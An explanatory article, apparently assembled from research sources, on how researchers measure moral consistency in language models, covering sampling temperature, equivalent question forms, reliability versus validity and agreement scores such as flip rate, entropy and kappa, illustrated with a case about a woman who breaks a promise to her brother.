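# Measuring moral consistency in language models: metrics, sampling randomness and the validity of questionnaires

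## What moral consistency means for a language model

In research on language models, moral consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same moral judgment about a case whenever the morally relevant facts are the same. A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them for help with personal problems such as family quarrels. To measure consistency, researchers give a model the same case several times, in the same or different words, and count how often its judgments agree.

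Outside this field, moral consistency usually also covers judgments across different situations. For example, a person who condemns a colleague's lie but excuses the same lie in a friend is inconsistent. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) start from this wider sense, in which a consistent person's values do not contradict each other from one kind of situation to the next, but then consider only situations that mean the same thing. This makes testing easier because researchers don't first have to decide which different cases fall under the same principle.

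A researcher might ask a model about Dana, who promised to help her brother move house on Saturday. On Friday evening a friend offered her a concert ticket for the same day, and she phoned her brother to cancel. Is Dana at fault? The underlying question, however it is worded, is an *item*. Each way of presenting it, including the wording and the order and labels of the answer options, is a *form*. The moral judgment the researcher reads off the answer is a *verdict*.

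### One answer is one draw

A language model contains no ruling on Dana that someone could look up. As Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary that might come next. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

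$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the *temperature*, the setting that controls how much chance enters each choice.

Suppose a model has to answer the question about Dana in one word, and that only "yes" (score 2) and "no" (score 1) have any real chance. At a temperature of 1 the probability of "yes" is $e^2/(e^2+e^1) = 7.39/10.11$, or about 0.73. Dividing the scores by a smaller number stretches the gap between them, and dividing by a larger number shrinks it:

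| Temperature | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

The last column is $2p(1-p)$, because two runs disagree when one gives "yes" and the other gives "no", in either order. The scores are the same in every row. In this one-word example, temperature only changes how often the less likely answer turns up, and can never make "no" the more likely answer.

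Real answers are longer. A model may write three paragraphs about promises and family before it blames Dana or clears her, and every token it writes becomes part of the text from which it computes the next one. A chance difference in the opening sentence can therefore carry the whole answer to the other verdict. So the probability of a verdict has to take in every text that amounts to it. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, write this down as the "action likelihood":

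$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c(a)} p(s \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $a$ is one of the possible choices, and $c(a)$ is the set of all token sequences $s$ that express that choice. Because the sum runs over many sequences, changing the temperature can now change which choice is more likely.

Nobody can list all those texts, so researchers estimate the sum by asking the question repeatedly and taking the share of answers on each side. If the model blames Dana in fifteen of twenty runs, the estimate is 0.75, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25/20}$, or about 0.10. A study that asks each question only once cannot distinguish a model that blames Dana 95% of the time from one that does so 55% of the time.

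Setting the temperature to 0 makes a model's answers more repeatable. The formula would require dividing by zero at that setting, so software generally takes the highest-scoring token at every step instead. Google Cloud still warns its customers that a small amount of variation is possible. Hydari and Iqbal trace such variation to the system that serves the model, for instance to rounding and to the other requests processed in the same batch. Temperature 0 also hides how strongly a model favors an answer. In the one-word example, a model whose probability of "yes" is 0.51 blames Dana every time at temperature 0, just like a model whose probability is 0.99.

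Researchers cannot always choose the temperature. Anthropic returns an error when a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 sets it to anything but the default, and Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) warn that the parameter can also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026. With such models, researchers can only ask the same question many times and count the answers.

### Asking again, rewording, and changing the facts

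A verdict on Dana can move after three quite different kinds of change to the prompt.

| Change | What the model receives | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| None | The original text, sent again | The verdict should stay; any difference is *sampling randomness* |
| Wording | "Having agreed to give her brother a hand with his move on Saturday, Dana rang him on Friday night to say she would not come, because a friend had a spare concert ticket. Is Dana at fault?" | The verdict should stay |
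| A morally relevant fact | The original text, except that Dana cancels because her daughter is in hospital | The verdict may move, and here it probably should |

The first row needs a qualification, because strictly it is the distribution of verdicts that should stay the same when a question is reworded. On a hard item, a model might blame Dana in 60% of runs and clear her in 40%, and keep to that split however a researcher words the question. Scherrer and colleagues distinguish this kind of uncertainty from sensitivity to the question's form, since a model can have either without the other. A stable distribution is still of little help to a user who asks once, gets one verdict and cannot see the split.

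A *framing effect* occurs when presentation systematically shifts the verdicts while the moral facts stay the same. A single changed verdict after a single rewording isn't enough to show one, because it could just as well result from random sampling. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, require every edit to preserve the morally relevant structure of the case, since otherwise a new verdict might be a proper response to a new case.

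This condition is hard to meet because it is difficult to write forms that are truly equivalent. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) alter everyday dilemmas in ways meant to keep the central conflict intact. Some edits, such as a change in the weather, clearly don't affect the moral question. Others have the narrator admit to having behaved this way before. If Dana mentioned that she had already cancelled on her brother twice, many people would count that as a fact about her conduct, and it isn't obvious that a harsher verdict would be a mistake.

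Changes of fact serve the opposite purpose, which is to check that a model's answers respond to the facts at all. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, borrow a standard from economists who survey people about goods with no market price. By that standard, answers should change in the right direction when a relevant fact changes, and should not change when an irrelevant one does. The right direction can be clear even when the verdict is not. Someone who does not know whether the concert makes Dana blameworthy can still be confident that a daughter in hospital does not make her more blameworthy.

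A model can fail this test even if it answers the same way every time a question is repeated. Alexander and Kling asked models to advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner water at a given yearly tax. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, at taxes from 20 to 3,000 dollars. They had not yet swapped the order of the "yes" and "no" options, so a general tendency to answer "yes" may explain the result. Either way, repeating the question at a single tax level would not have shown that the model's answers stayed the same as the tax rose.

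### Why researchers measure consistency

Most tests of language models have an answer key. Some moral items can have one too. Scherrer and colleagues include hundreds of clear cases, such as whether to brake for a pedestrian, and hundreds in which neither option is clearly preferable, such as whether to tell a white lie. Dana's case is closer to the second group. Reasonable people would want to know how much other help her brother had, and would still disagree once they knew. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that when a question has no defined correct answer, researchers can't dismiss a model's sensitivity to wording as noise around the true one.

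One substitute for an answer key is the human majority's answer. But Alexander and Kling note that human answers are themselves uncertain, and that a model could reason well without reproducing them. Good human data is also getting harder to collect. Kilov and colleagues cite estimates that between 30% and 90% of responses on online survey platforms may be compromised, some because AI wrote them. The width of that range suggests that the extent of the problem is largely unknown. Another substitute is to have a second model grade the first, but this only works if the grader already has the moral competence the researcher set out to test. Researchers can compare a model's answers with each other without needing a human majority or a grader.

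Such a comparison can reveal errors without an answer key. Suppose that twenty equivalent forms of Dana's case produce twelve verdicts of "at fault" and eight of "not at fault". If exactly one of these verdicts is right, at least eight of the answers are wrong. If both verdicts are defensible, there may be no errors, but the advice is still arbitrary, because two people in Dana's position get opposite answers when they word the case differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva consider this inequitable, since the outcome then depends partly on how well someone can present a story.

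There is also an older argument from ethics. Bonagiri and colleagues open by quoting the philosophers Campbell and Kumar, who wrote in 2012 that without a concern for consistency "one's moral responses would be unpredictable and one's character unreliable". Campbell and Kumar were writing about people, and whether a language model has anything like a character is open to dispute. Their point about predictability still applies to models, because a user cannot sensibly rely on advice that would have been the opposite a minute later.

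### Reliability and validity

All testing depends on reliability and validity, which people often confuse in everyday speech. *Reliability* is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or uses an equivalent form. *Validity* is how well it measures what people say it measures.

Imagine a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy. A woman who weighs 70 kilos steps on it three times and gets 72, 72 and 72. The scale is highly reliable, and as a measure of her weight it is wrong. The textbook definition of reliability shows why repetition can never expose the fault. Write each reading as

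$$X = W + b + E$$

where $W$ is the person's real weight, $b$ is the constant bias of two kilos, and $E$ is random error that differs from reading to reading. Reliability, measured over a group of people, is the share of the variation in readings that comes from real differences between them:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(W)}{\operatorname{Var}(W) + \operatorname{Var}(E)}$$

The formula for reliability does not include the bias $b$. If the weights in the group have a variance of 100 and the random error has a variance of 1, reliability is 100/101, or about 0.99, even if the scale reads twenty kilos too heavy.

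The reverse case is a scale with no bias but large random error. *Is It All About the Form?*, a paper on how medical teachers rate trainees, describes a hypothetical home scale that shows 87, 205 and 147 pounds within three minutes. Its readings support no conclusion about anyone's weight. The formula gives the correlation between readings and real weights as the square root of the reliability. When random error varies as much as weight does, reliability is 0.5 and the correlation is 0.71. As the error grows further, the correlation falls towards zero. Reliability is therefore necessary for validity in this sense, but not sufficient.

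A constant bias is the milder kind of failure. If a scale always reads two kilos too high, anyone who knows this can subtract them, and even the uncorrected readings are valid for measuring changes in weight, though not weight itself. *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, a paper on memory research, describes a worse failure, in which someone uses a measuring tape to find out the color of a table. The tape may give the same number every time, but no correction can make that number a measure of color.

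If a language model's verdict changes with the wording of a question, the model is inconsistent, and any test that used only one wording is unreliable. A steady verdict, however, doesn't show why the model reached it. A model that blames Dana in all twenty runs, in every form of the question, may be giving weight to her promise, or it may blame whomever the question is about. The count of agreements is the same in both cases. Training can also raise this count without improving the model's moral judgment, as De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) showed in *Consistency Is Not Validity* by making a model's verdicts less dependent on the order of the options. Tests of AI in general carry the same risk. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) observes that a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, can reproduce its score while covering too little of what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters*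 (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, warns that a high score on a test of low validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

Anyone interpreting a model's moral test results therefore faces two questions. One is how much of the observed inconsistency comes from framing and how much from chance. In the one-word example at temperature 1, two runs of the identical prompt disagree 39% of the time. Suppose a researcher compared one answer to the original wording with one answer to a new wording, over many such items, and found that 39% of verdicts changed. This would be no evidence of a framing effect, because repeating the original prompt would change verdicts as often. That background rate of disagreement is the *noise floor*, and until researchers measure it, a changed verdict is only weak evidence of a framing effect.

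Another question is whether questionnaires written for people measure anything stable in models. The main example is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), a 30-item self-report test of which moral concerns a person endorses. In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues doubted that such questionnaires are valid for models, because a survey of someone's traits or principles assumes a respondent with agency, and because a model's answers to abstract questions may not match its choices in concrete cases. For example, a model might endorse loyalty to family on the questionnaire but, in nineteen of twenty responses, advise someone to choose a concert over a family obligation.

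## Writing different questions that ask the same thing

To test whether a model's verdict on Dana depends on wording, a researcher needs several questions about her that mean the same thing. The four common ways to write them differ in how much of the text changes and how tightly the researcher controls the change.

### Templates, paraphrases, edits and crossed forms

The most tightly controlled method is the fixed template. The researcher writes the story once, puts it into a few standard question frames, and lists the answer options in both orders. One form of Dana's case might end "Which is true? A: Dana is at fault. B: Dana is not at fault", and another might swap the two statements. Scherrer and colleagues made six forms of every item this way. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked models whom a self-driving car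 with failed brakes should save, and listed each pair of possible victims in both orders. Because the story never changes, the researcher can't alter the moral facts by accident, but also can't learn how models respond when different people tell the same story in their own words.

Researchers usually have another language model paraphrase the whole question. A paraphrase of Dana's case might read: "Dana's brother was counting on her to help him move on Saturday. The night before, someone offered her a concert ticket, and she called it off. Did she do something wrong?" This sounds natural, but it leaves out the promise, and her brother might have counted on her without one. Paraphrases in real studies can change the meaning in the same way. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 write five versions of their opening line, in which the car is about to cause one of two sides to die. Four versions keep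 the death, but one only puts the two sides "at risk".

A story edit changes one feature of the text and is supposed to leave the rest unchanged. For example, a researcher might add that it was raining when Dana phoned her brother. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva made eleven kinds of edit to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

The fourth method, full crossing, combines several features in every possible way. Suppose a researcher has two tellings of Dana's story, two questions ("Is Dana at fault?" and "Is Dana blameless?") and two orders for the options "yes" and "no". Crossing them gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 forms. If the researcher compared only "Is Dana at fault? Yes or no" with "Is Dana blameless? No or yes", a changed verdict could come from the question or from the order. With all eight forms, the researcher can compare the two questions with the order fixed, or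 the two orders with the question fixed. The drawback is that each additional two-way feature doubles the number of forms. Five such features make 32 forms, and running each form twenty times produces 640 answers about Dana alone.

### How the SaGE paraphrases came about

Bonagiri and colleagues used model-written paraphrases for SaGE, their consistency score. They took their questions from *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022), a collection of questions and chatbot replies. Ziems, Yu and colleagues started with nearly 5 million posts on AskReddit, a forum for open-ended questions. They kept a post only if the question and its top answer each contained both a word from a dictionary of moral terms and a strongly subjective word. They put the remaining 217,700 questions to three chatbots, filtered the replies for moral content, and had people annotate a random sample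 of about 38,000 question-reply pairs.

Bonagiri and colleagues drew 10,000 questions at random from this corpus and had Vicuna-13b, an openly available chatbot model, write five paraphrases of each. The prompt included one worked example and an instruction to be concise and keep the meaning. They then kept paraphrases that scored above 0.8 on ParaScore, an automatic measure that rewards similar meaning and different wording. The resulting set has 50,000 questions, and Bonagiri and colleagues warn that no human fully monitored the paraphrases.

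*Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the work, reports ten paraphrases per question and compares the paraphrases with each other. They averaged 0.748 on BERTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how close two texts are in meaning. If questions that are supposed to mean the same thing score only 0.748, answers could also score well below 1 without disagreeing.

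A more basic problem is that some source questions have several compatible answers. One question in the corpus is "When is it worth it to fight a losing battle?" A model might answer "when your family is in danger" to one paraphrase and "when you would regret not trying" to another, and a person could sincerely give both answers. Dana's case is easier to score because "at fault" and "not at fault" exclude each other. A keyword filter also lets through questions that contain a moral word but don't call for a moral judgment. When Bonagiri and colleagues needed questions for human annotators, they picked 500 that asked for a moral opinion, which suggests that many of the others did not.

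### Checking that two forms are equivalent

A similarity threshold, such as the one on ParaScore, is easy to apply to every paraphrase, but it can miss a one-word change that alters the moral meaning. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) lists 30 moral scenarios with reworded versions that look similar but mean something else. In one, a person cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him" in the original and "to shave him" in the reworded version. Only one letter differs, so any measure that relies on shared words will rate the two as nearly identical.

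Human readers would catch that example, but they miss or dispute subtler ones. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers audit 100 edited stories, and both found the core conflict intact in all 100. The reviewers also looked for unintended changes. One flagged 19 stories and the other flagged 8, with only one story in common. They agreed on 75 stories, when flagging at random at those rates would have produced agreement on about 76. The reviewers passed nearly all the stories overall, so they presumably thought most of these changes were minor. But the audit is weak evidence that the edits made no unintended changes, because the reviewers did not recognize the same ones.

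In a back-check, a further judge, often another model, decides whether the paraphrase still matches the original. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes an unusually careful back-check. The study tests whether models will rescue a healthy animal or person from a minor nuisance before saving an object that the same nuisance would ruin. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote all 285 questions and was told not to add hazards, moral rules or further options. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, then judged whether each rewrite kept the meaning and the constraints, read naturally and really changed the wording. Either judge could reject a rewrite, and 262 passed. The researchers read 50 of these themselves and found no change of meaning. This is reassuring, but if 12 of the 262 were faulty, a random sample of 50 would still miss all of them about 7% of the time.

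Model judges can also miss the same differences in meaning as the models under test. Another scenario in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* describes someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. In the altered version, the person pays off debts before buying food for their children. The average human rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's rose slightly, from 3.70 to 3.81. A judge that rated the two versions this similarly might well accept the second as a paraphrase of the first.

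Translating a question can also change its meaning. Jin and colleagues used Google Translate to put their scenarios into 107 languages, and crowd workers rated the translations in 44 of them. About 89% of those 44 languages averaged at least 3 out of 5, but a 3 only meant that the translation conveyed "a substantial amount" of the meaning. Some languages had only one rater. If a model gives different verdicts in two languages, part of the difference may come from the translation.

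### Edits that may change the evidence

Better checking cannot settle every case, because people can understand both texts perfectly and still disagree about whether the difference matters morally.

Retelling a first-person story in the third person can change how credible it is, even when the events stay the same. If Dana writes "I explained it to him calmly", she is describing her own behavior and has an interest in the verdict, so a sensible reader might discount the claim. "Dana explained it to him calmly" comes from a narrator with no apparent stake. A model that trusted the second version more, and so judged Dana more kindly, would be making a defensible inference. A harsher judgment of the third-person version would be harder to justify on these grounds.

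Rewriting a first-person account in the third person often changes more than the pronouns. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for "clear and neutral language", which can remove contempt or remorse from the narrator's voice. In one of their examples, a dispute over a chair that the narrator's ex had given away, "my ex" becomes "their partner". The third-person versions also came with different answer labels, so a changed verdict could be due to the labels. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that these rewrites can subtly shift who seems to have acted and how prominent that person's intentions are.

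Adding "everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" leaves the events alone but does supply some evidence. How much depends on who was asked. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the narrator acted rightly or wrongly. Suppose also that loyal friends approve in 90% of cases where the narrator was right and in 80% of cases where the narrator was wrong. Then, by Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{approval}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.53$$

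The friends' approval should shift the reader's judgment only slightly in the narrator's favor. Approval from impartial people who had heard both sides, and who approved of only 30% of wrong actions, would raise the probability to 0.75. A slight shift is enough to change the verdict on a borderline item, but on a clear item the same sentence should not change the verdict from blame to innocence. The edit also sometimes replaces criticism with praise, because Van Nuenen and Sachdeva told the editing model to remove contradictory statements such as "Everyone says I messed up".

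Deleting even a short sentence can remove a morally important fact. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the removal of one non-essential background sentence, amounting to at most about 10% of the text. But "She had promised to help" is only five words, and without it there is mostly no case against Dana. In one of their printed examples, the editing model removed the narrator's age, height and weight from a story about body image, and at least three of the four tested models changed their verdict. The models may have been unstable, but it is hard to call the change an error, because a narrator's weight can plainly matter to whether a remark about bodies was cruel.

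Replacing "approve" with "oppose" has different effects depending on where the word stands. If the question changes from "Do you approve of Dana's decision?" to "Do you oppose Dana's decision?", the moral evidence is the same but the answer should usually reverse:

| "Do you approve?" | "Do you oppose?" | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Consistent, in Dana's favor |
| No | Yes | Consistent, against Dana |
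| No | No | Consistent if the model is neutral |
| Yes | Yes | Contradictory |

Simply counting changed answers would mark the first two rows as inconsistent and the last as consistent. The third row shows that even reversing the scoring isn't enough, since someone might neither approve of a decision nor oppose it, whereas "at fault" and "not at fault" leave no third option.

If the word is in the story, the edit changes a fact. "Her brother approved of her going to the concert" and "Her brother opposed her going to the concert" describe different situations, and a model should be free to judge them differently. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), a study of medical dilemmas, uses such reversals as a control, to check that the models respond to a key phrase at all. For example, a patient who preferred one treatment now prefers the other. The study also includes ordinary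 paraphrases that change between 20% and 100% of the words in the phrase.

### Choosing forms and weighting them

Even a set of perfectly equivalent forms is a selection from a much larger number of possible ones. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), which deals with factual multiple-choice tests, makes the point that nobody can list all the natural paraphrases of a sentence, so researchers can only sample them. They then have to decide how much each form counts. Scherrer and colleagues write the average over forms as

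$$p(a \mid \mathcal{Z}(x)) = \sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} p(a \mid z(x))\, p(z)$$

where $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of forms, $z(x)$ is item $x$ in form $z$, and $p(z)$ is the weight of that form. Ideally, $p(z)$ would be how often people really ask the question in that way. Scherrer and colleagues consider this hard to establish, because it would take a model of how a typical user asks. They leave the choice to the analyst and give their own forms equal weight.

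The choice can decide the result. Suppose a model blames Dana with these probabilities:

| Form | Probability of "at fault" | Equal weights | Weights if most users write casually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal question | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.1 |
| Plain question | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| Casual message | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.7 |
| Weighted average | | 0.57 | 0.35 |

The model tends to blame Dana with equal weights and to clear her with the other weights, although its answers are the same. The range from 0.2 to 0.9 is worth reporting next to the average because it does not depend on the weights, though it does depend on which forms the researcher thought of including.

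Inconsistency scores have the same problem. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report an overall *flip rate* of 12.4%, which is the share of verdicts that differ from the verdict on the original text. Their eleven edits are three surface changes, two changes of narrator and six additions meant to sway the judge, such as the friends' approval. Weighting these three groups equally would raise the rate to 14.2%. Neither figure estimates how often real users would get a different verdict by telling the story differently, because nobody knows how often they make each kind of change.

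Paraphrases from one model are also a narrow sample. Because Vicuna is instructed to be concise, it tends to write short, tidy questions, whereas someone upset about a family quarrel may write four rambling paragraphs with typing errors. Using fifty Vicuna paraphrases instead of five would show more precisely how models respond to Vicuna's style, but not necessarily how they respond to people.

### When the model that writes the forms is related to the model under test

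Paraphrases written by a language model may also favor some of the tested models. Language models tend to produce wording to which they assign high probability, and *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* argues that a model can score lower on a factual test just because the wording is uncommon in its training data. If familiar wording also makes moral verdicts steadier, a model will look more consistent on paraphrases that it or a closely related model wrote.

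This worry applies to the SaGE set. The version of Vicuna that wrote its paraphrases is Llama 2 with further training, and two of the eleven models that Bonagiri and colleagues tested are Llama 2 models. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Gemini 2.5 Flash to make their edits and excluded it from the models they tested, though they accept that traces of its style may still have had an effect. Jin and colleagues tried GPT-4's paraphrases only on two Llama 3 models.

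The overlap can also arise when a tested model helps to check the rewrites. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, GLM 5.3 Flash helped to decide which rewrites to keep and was one of the models tested on them. It could have rejected rewrites that it interpreted differently from the originals, which would have made its answers look more consistent. The results show no sign of this. The share of answers in which GLM put the animal or person first rose from 17.4% to 19.5% on the rewrites. For Kimi K3, which took no part in the checking, the share fell from 16.7% to 15.7%. Neither change is distinguishable from chance. But these are averages over 262 questions, and changes in opposite directions on individual questions would cancel out. A more direct test would have two unrelated models each write a full set of paraphrases, and compare how consistent each is on its own set and on the other's.

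## Scores for consistency and what each one counts

After collecting a model's verdicts on several equivalent forms of an item, a researcher scores how well they agree. Suppose a model is asked in five different forms whether it was permissible for Dana to cancel, and it answers "permissible" to four and "not permissible" to one. Depending on the score used, the model is 80% or 60% consistent. On a scale where 0 means full agreement and 1 means an even split, it gets 0.72. All three numbers are correct, but a reader who sees only one can easily get the wrong impression.

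### Three scores for one item

The simplest score is the *majority share*, the fraction of verdicts that match the most common one. Here it is 4/5, or 80%.

*Pairwise agreement* is the chance that two different verdicts, picked at random from the set, match. If $n_c$ of the $n$ verdicts fall in category $c$, it is

$$A = \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{n(n-1)} = \frac{4 \times 3 + 1 \times 0}{5 \times 4} = 0.60$$

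Five verdicts make ten pairs. Six of these pairs join two "permissible" verdicts, and the other four include the one verdict that differs. The share of pairs that match, here 60%, estimates how often two people who word the same question differently would get the same advice.

*Normalised entropy* measures how widely the verdicts spread over the available categories. If $p_c$ is the share of verdicts in category $c$ and $k$ is the number of categories,

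$$H = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log p_c}{\log k}$$

With shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and two categories, $H$ is 0.72. Higher entropy means less consistency. The scale is steep near zero, so one differing verdict among five moves the score almost three quarters of the way to its maximum. The score also depends on $k$. If the researcher had offered "unsure" as a third option and the model had never used it, the same five verdicts would score 0.46.

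Some studies leave out the division by $\log k$. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) uses an entropy measure from Scherrer and colleagues without this division, so its scores run from 0 to $\log k$. It asked four models about each moral scenario six times and found that Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most consistent on average and OpenAI's o3 was the most variable. Because the six queries repeated the same scenario, these scores reflect sampling randomness. The formula is the same whether the answers come from repeated or reworded questions, so an entropy score is hard to interpret without knowing which the researcher used.

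The number of forms matters as well. The last row of this table gives the average scores of a model that decides each of its five verdicts by tossing a fair coin:

| Five verdicts | Majority share | Pairwise agreement | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Coin tosses, on average | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

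The coin-tossing model has an average majority share of 69%, which could be mistaken for moderate consistency. With only two forms per item, the average would be 75%. The model's average entropy is 0.83, although a fair coin has an entropy of 1, because answers in a small sample tend to be less evenly split than the underlying probabilities. Its pairwise agreement averages 0.50 regardless of the number of forms, so this is the safest of the three scores for comparing studies of different sizes.

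A stricter score counts an item as consistent only if all its verdicts match. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased factual and mathematical questions and found that up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases produced conflicting answers. The same model will score worse on this measure as researchers add forms of each item. If each verdict independently has a 5% chance of differing from the model's usual one, about 23% of items will show a conflict with five forms and about 40% with ten.

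### Flip rates depend on the reference form

The flip rate compares each altered form with a reference form, usually the original text. For $N$ items it is

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[v_i^{\text{alt}} \neq v_i^{\text{ref}}]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two verdicts on item $i$ differ and 0 if they match. In Dana's case the result depends heavily on the choice of reference. If the original text produced one of the four "permissible" verdicts, one of the four other forms flips, or 25%. If it produced the "not permissible" verdict, all four flip. Averaging over all five possible references gives 40%, which is exactly one minus the pairwise agreement.

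A flip rate makes sense when the reference wording has a special status, for instance because a person wrote it and a machine wrote the variants. If all the wordings are equally good, there is no reason to measure changes against one in particular. Faghih and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing the answer to the original wording with the majority answer across all the wordings. In Dana's case, the two differ only if the original is the one wording that got a different answer from the other four.

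Their results also show why researchers count changes item by item. Replacing GPT-3.5's original answers with the majority answers raised its accuracy by only half a percentage point on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. But 16.5% of the questions received a different grade, with gains and losses nearly cancelling out. Similarly, a model's moral verdicts could change while the share of people it blames stays almost the same.

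Moral studies now often report flip rates with a margin of error. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), a study of moral judgments across languages, gives rates for nine models, from 15.9% for GLM to 31.8% for Ernie, with a mean of 20.2%. The 95% confidence intervals average only about 3.6 points wide, but they come from resampling the data, and each model answered each prompt just once at temperature 0. The intervals therefore show how much the rates might change with a different selection of items, but not with repeated runs of the same prompts.

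### Agreement that would happen anyway

Suppose a model judges 95% of everything permissible, whatever the item. If its verdicts on two forms of an item were independent draws, they would still agree with probability

$$0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905$$

An agreement of 90.5% looks good, but here it reflects only the model's general leniency. *Kappa* is a family of scores that corrects for this:

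$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement, averaged over items, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if the verdicts were unrelated to the items. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the lenient model, $P_o$ and $P_e$ are both 0.905, so kappa is 0. A model that splits its verdicts evenly between "permissible" and "not permissible" has a $P_e$ of 0.5, so the same 90.5% agreement gives it a kappa of 0.81.

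Raw agreement and kappa measure different things. Someone who asks the lenient model for advice will get the same verdict from two wordings nine times out of ten, so a kappa of zero would mislead them. But an objection to an item in one wording doesn't help predict whether the model will object to it in another. The objections are therefore useless to a researcher who wants to know which actions the model judges wrong, which the 90.5% raw agreement doesn't show.

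Kappa can also fall to zero because of a single changed answer. If a model judges 100 items in two forms, answering "permissible" to all 100 in one form and to 99 in the other, observed and expected agreement are both 99%, so kappa is zero. If the model answered "permissible" every time, kappa would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero. Statisticians call this sensitivity to lopsided verdicts the prevalence paradox. It is a serious problem for moral items, because a set of clear cases may well be lopsided by design.

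The two best-known versions of kappa differ in how they calculate $P_e$. *Cohen's kappa* compares two forms and uses each form's own verdict rates, so $P_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$, where $p_{1c}$ is the share of verdict $c$ under the first form and $p_{2c}$ its share under the second. *Fleiss' kappa* handles any number of forms and pools their rates, so $P_e = \sum_c \bar p_c^{\,2}$. The results are usually close, but they differ when one form is systematically harsher. Suppose a model answers "permissible" to 95% of items in a polite form and to 60% in a blunt one. The two forms can then agree on at most 65% of items. At that maximum, Cohen's kappa is 0.15 and Fleiss' kappa is about zero. Cohen's kappa is higher because its $P_e$ already allows for the difference in harshness between the forms, which is the effect researchers want to detect in a study of framing.

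Neither version works on a single item. For five verdicts on Dana alone, Fleiss' formula gives −0.25 for every non-unanimous split, because it estimates chance agreement from those same five verdicts.

Researchers differ in which score they report. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, trained models to give the same label to between 4 and 15 versions of each prompt, and measured success by observed agreement. Zhou and colleagues (2022), whose earlier training method had the same aim, reported Fleiss' kappa. Reporting both scores with the overall share of each verdict is the most informative option, because the shares can show that kappa is low despite high agreement because one verdict is much more common than the others.

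An overall score can also hide a mixture of easy and hard items. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five models from different companies and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that allows for missing answers. With the models' reasoning modes off or at the lowest setting, alpha was 0.78. But all five models gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios, and on the other 21 alpha was only 0.08. The overall score therefore describes neither group well, although the 0.08 is low partly because Madur selected those 21 scenarios for having at least one model that disagreed. This meant that no more than six of the ten possible pairs of models could match on any of them, and on average 5.4 did.

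The same study also tests the effect of wording, using ten items phrased in two ways each. Every model gave matching verdicts on nine or all ten items, whether or not it reasoned first. These scores are much higher than the older results below would suggest, but one changed verdict moves a score by ten percentage points, and Madur puts the margin of error at about 20 points either way. With so few items, the test can rule out very erratic models but can't rank the consistent ones.

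### An applied case: five ways to introduce a trolley problem

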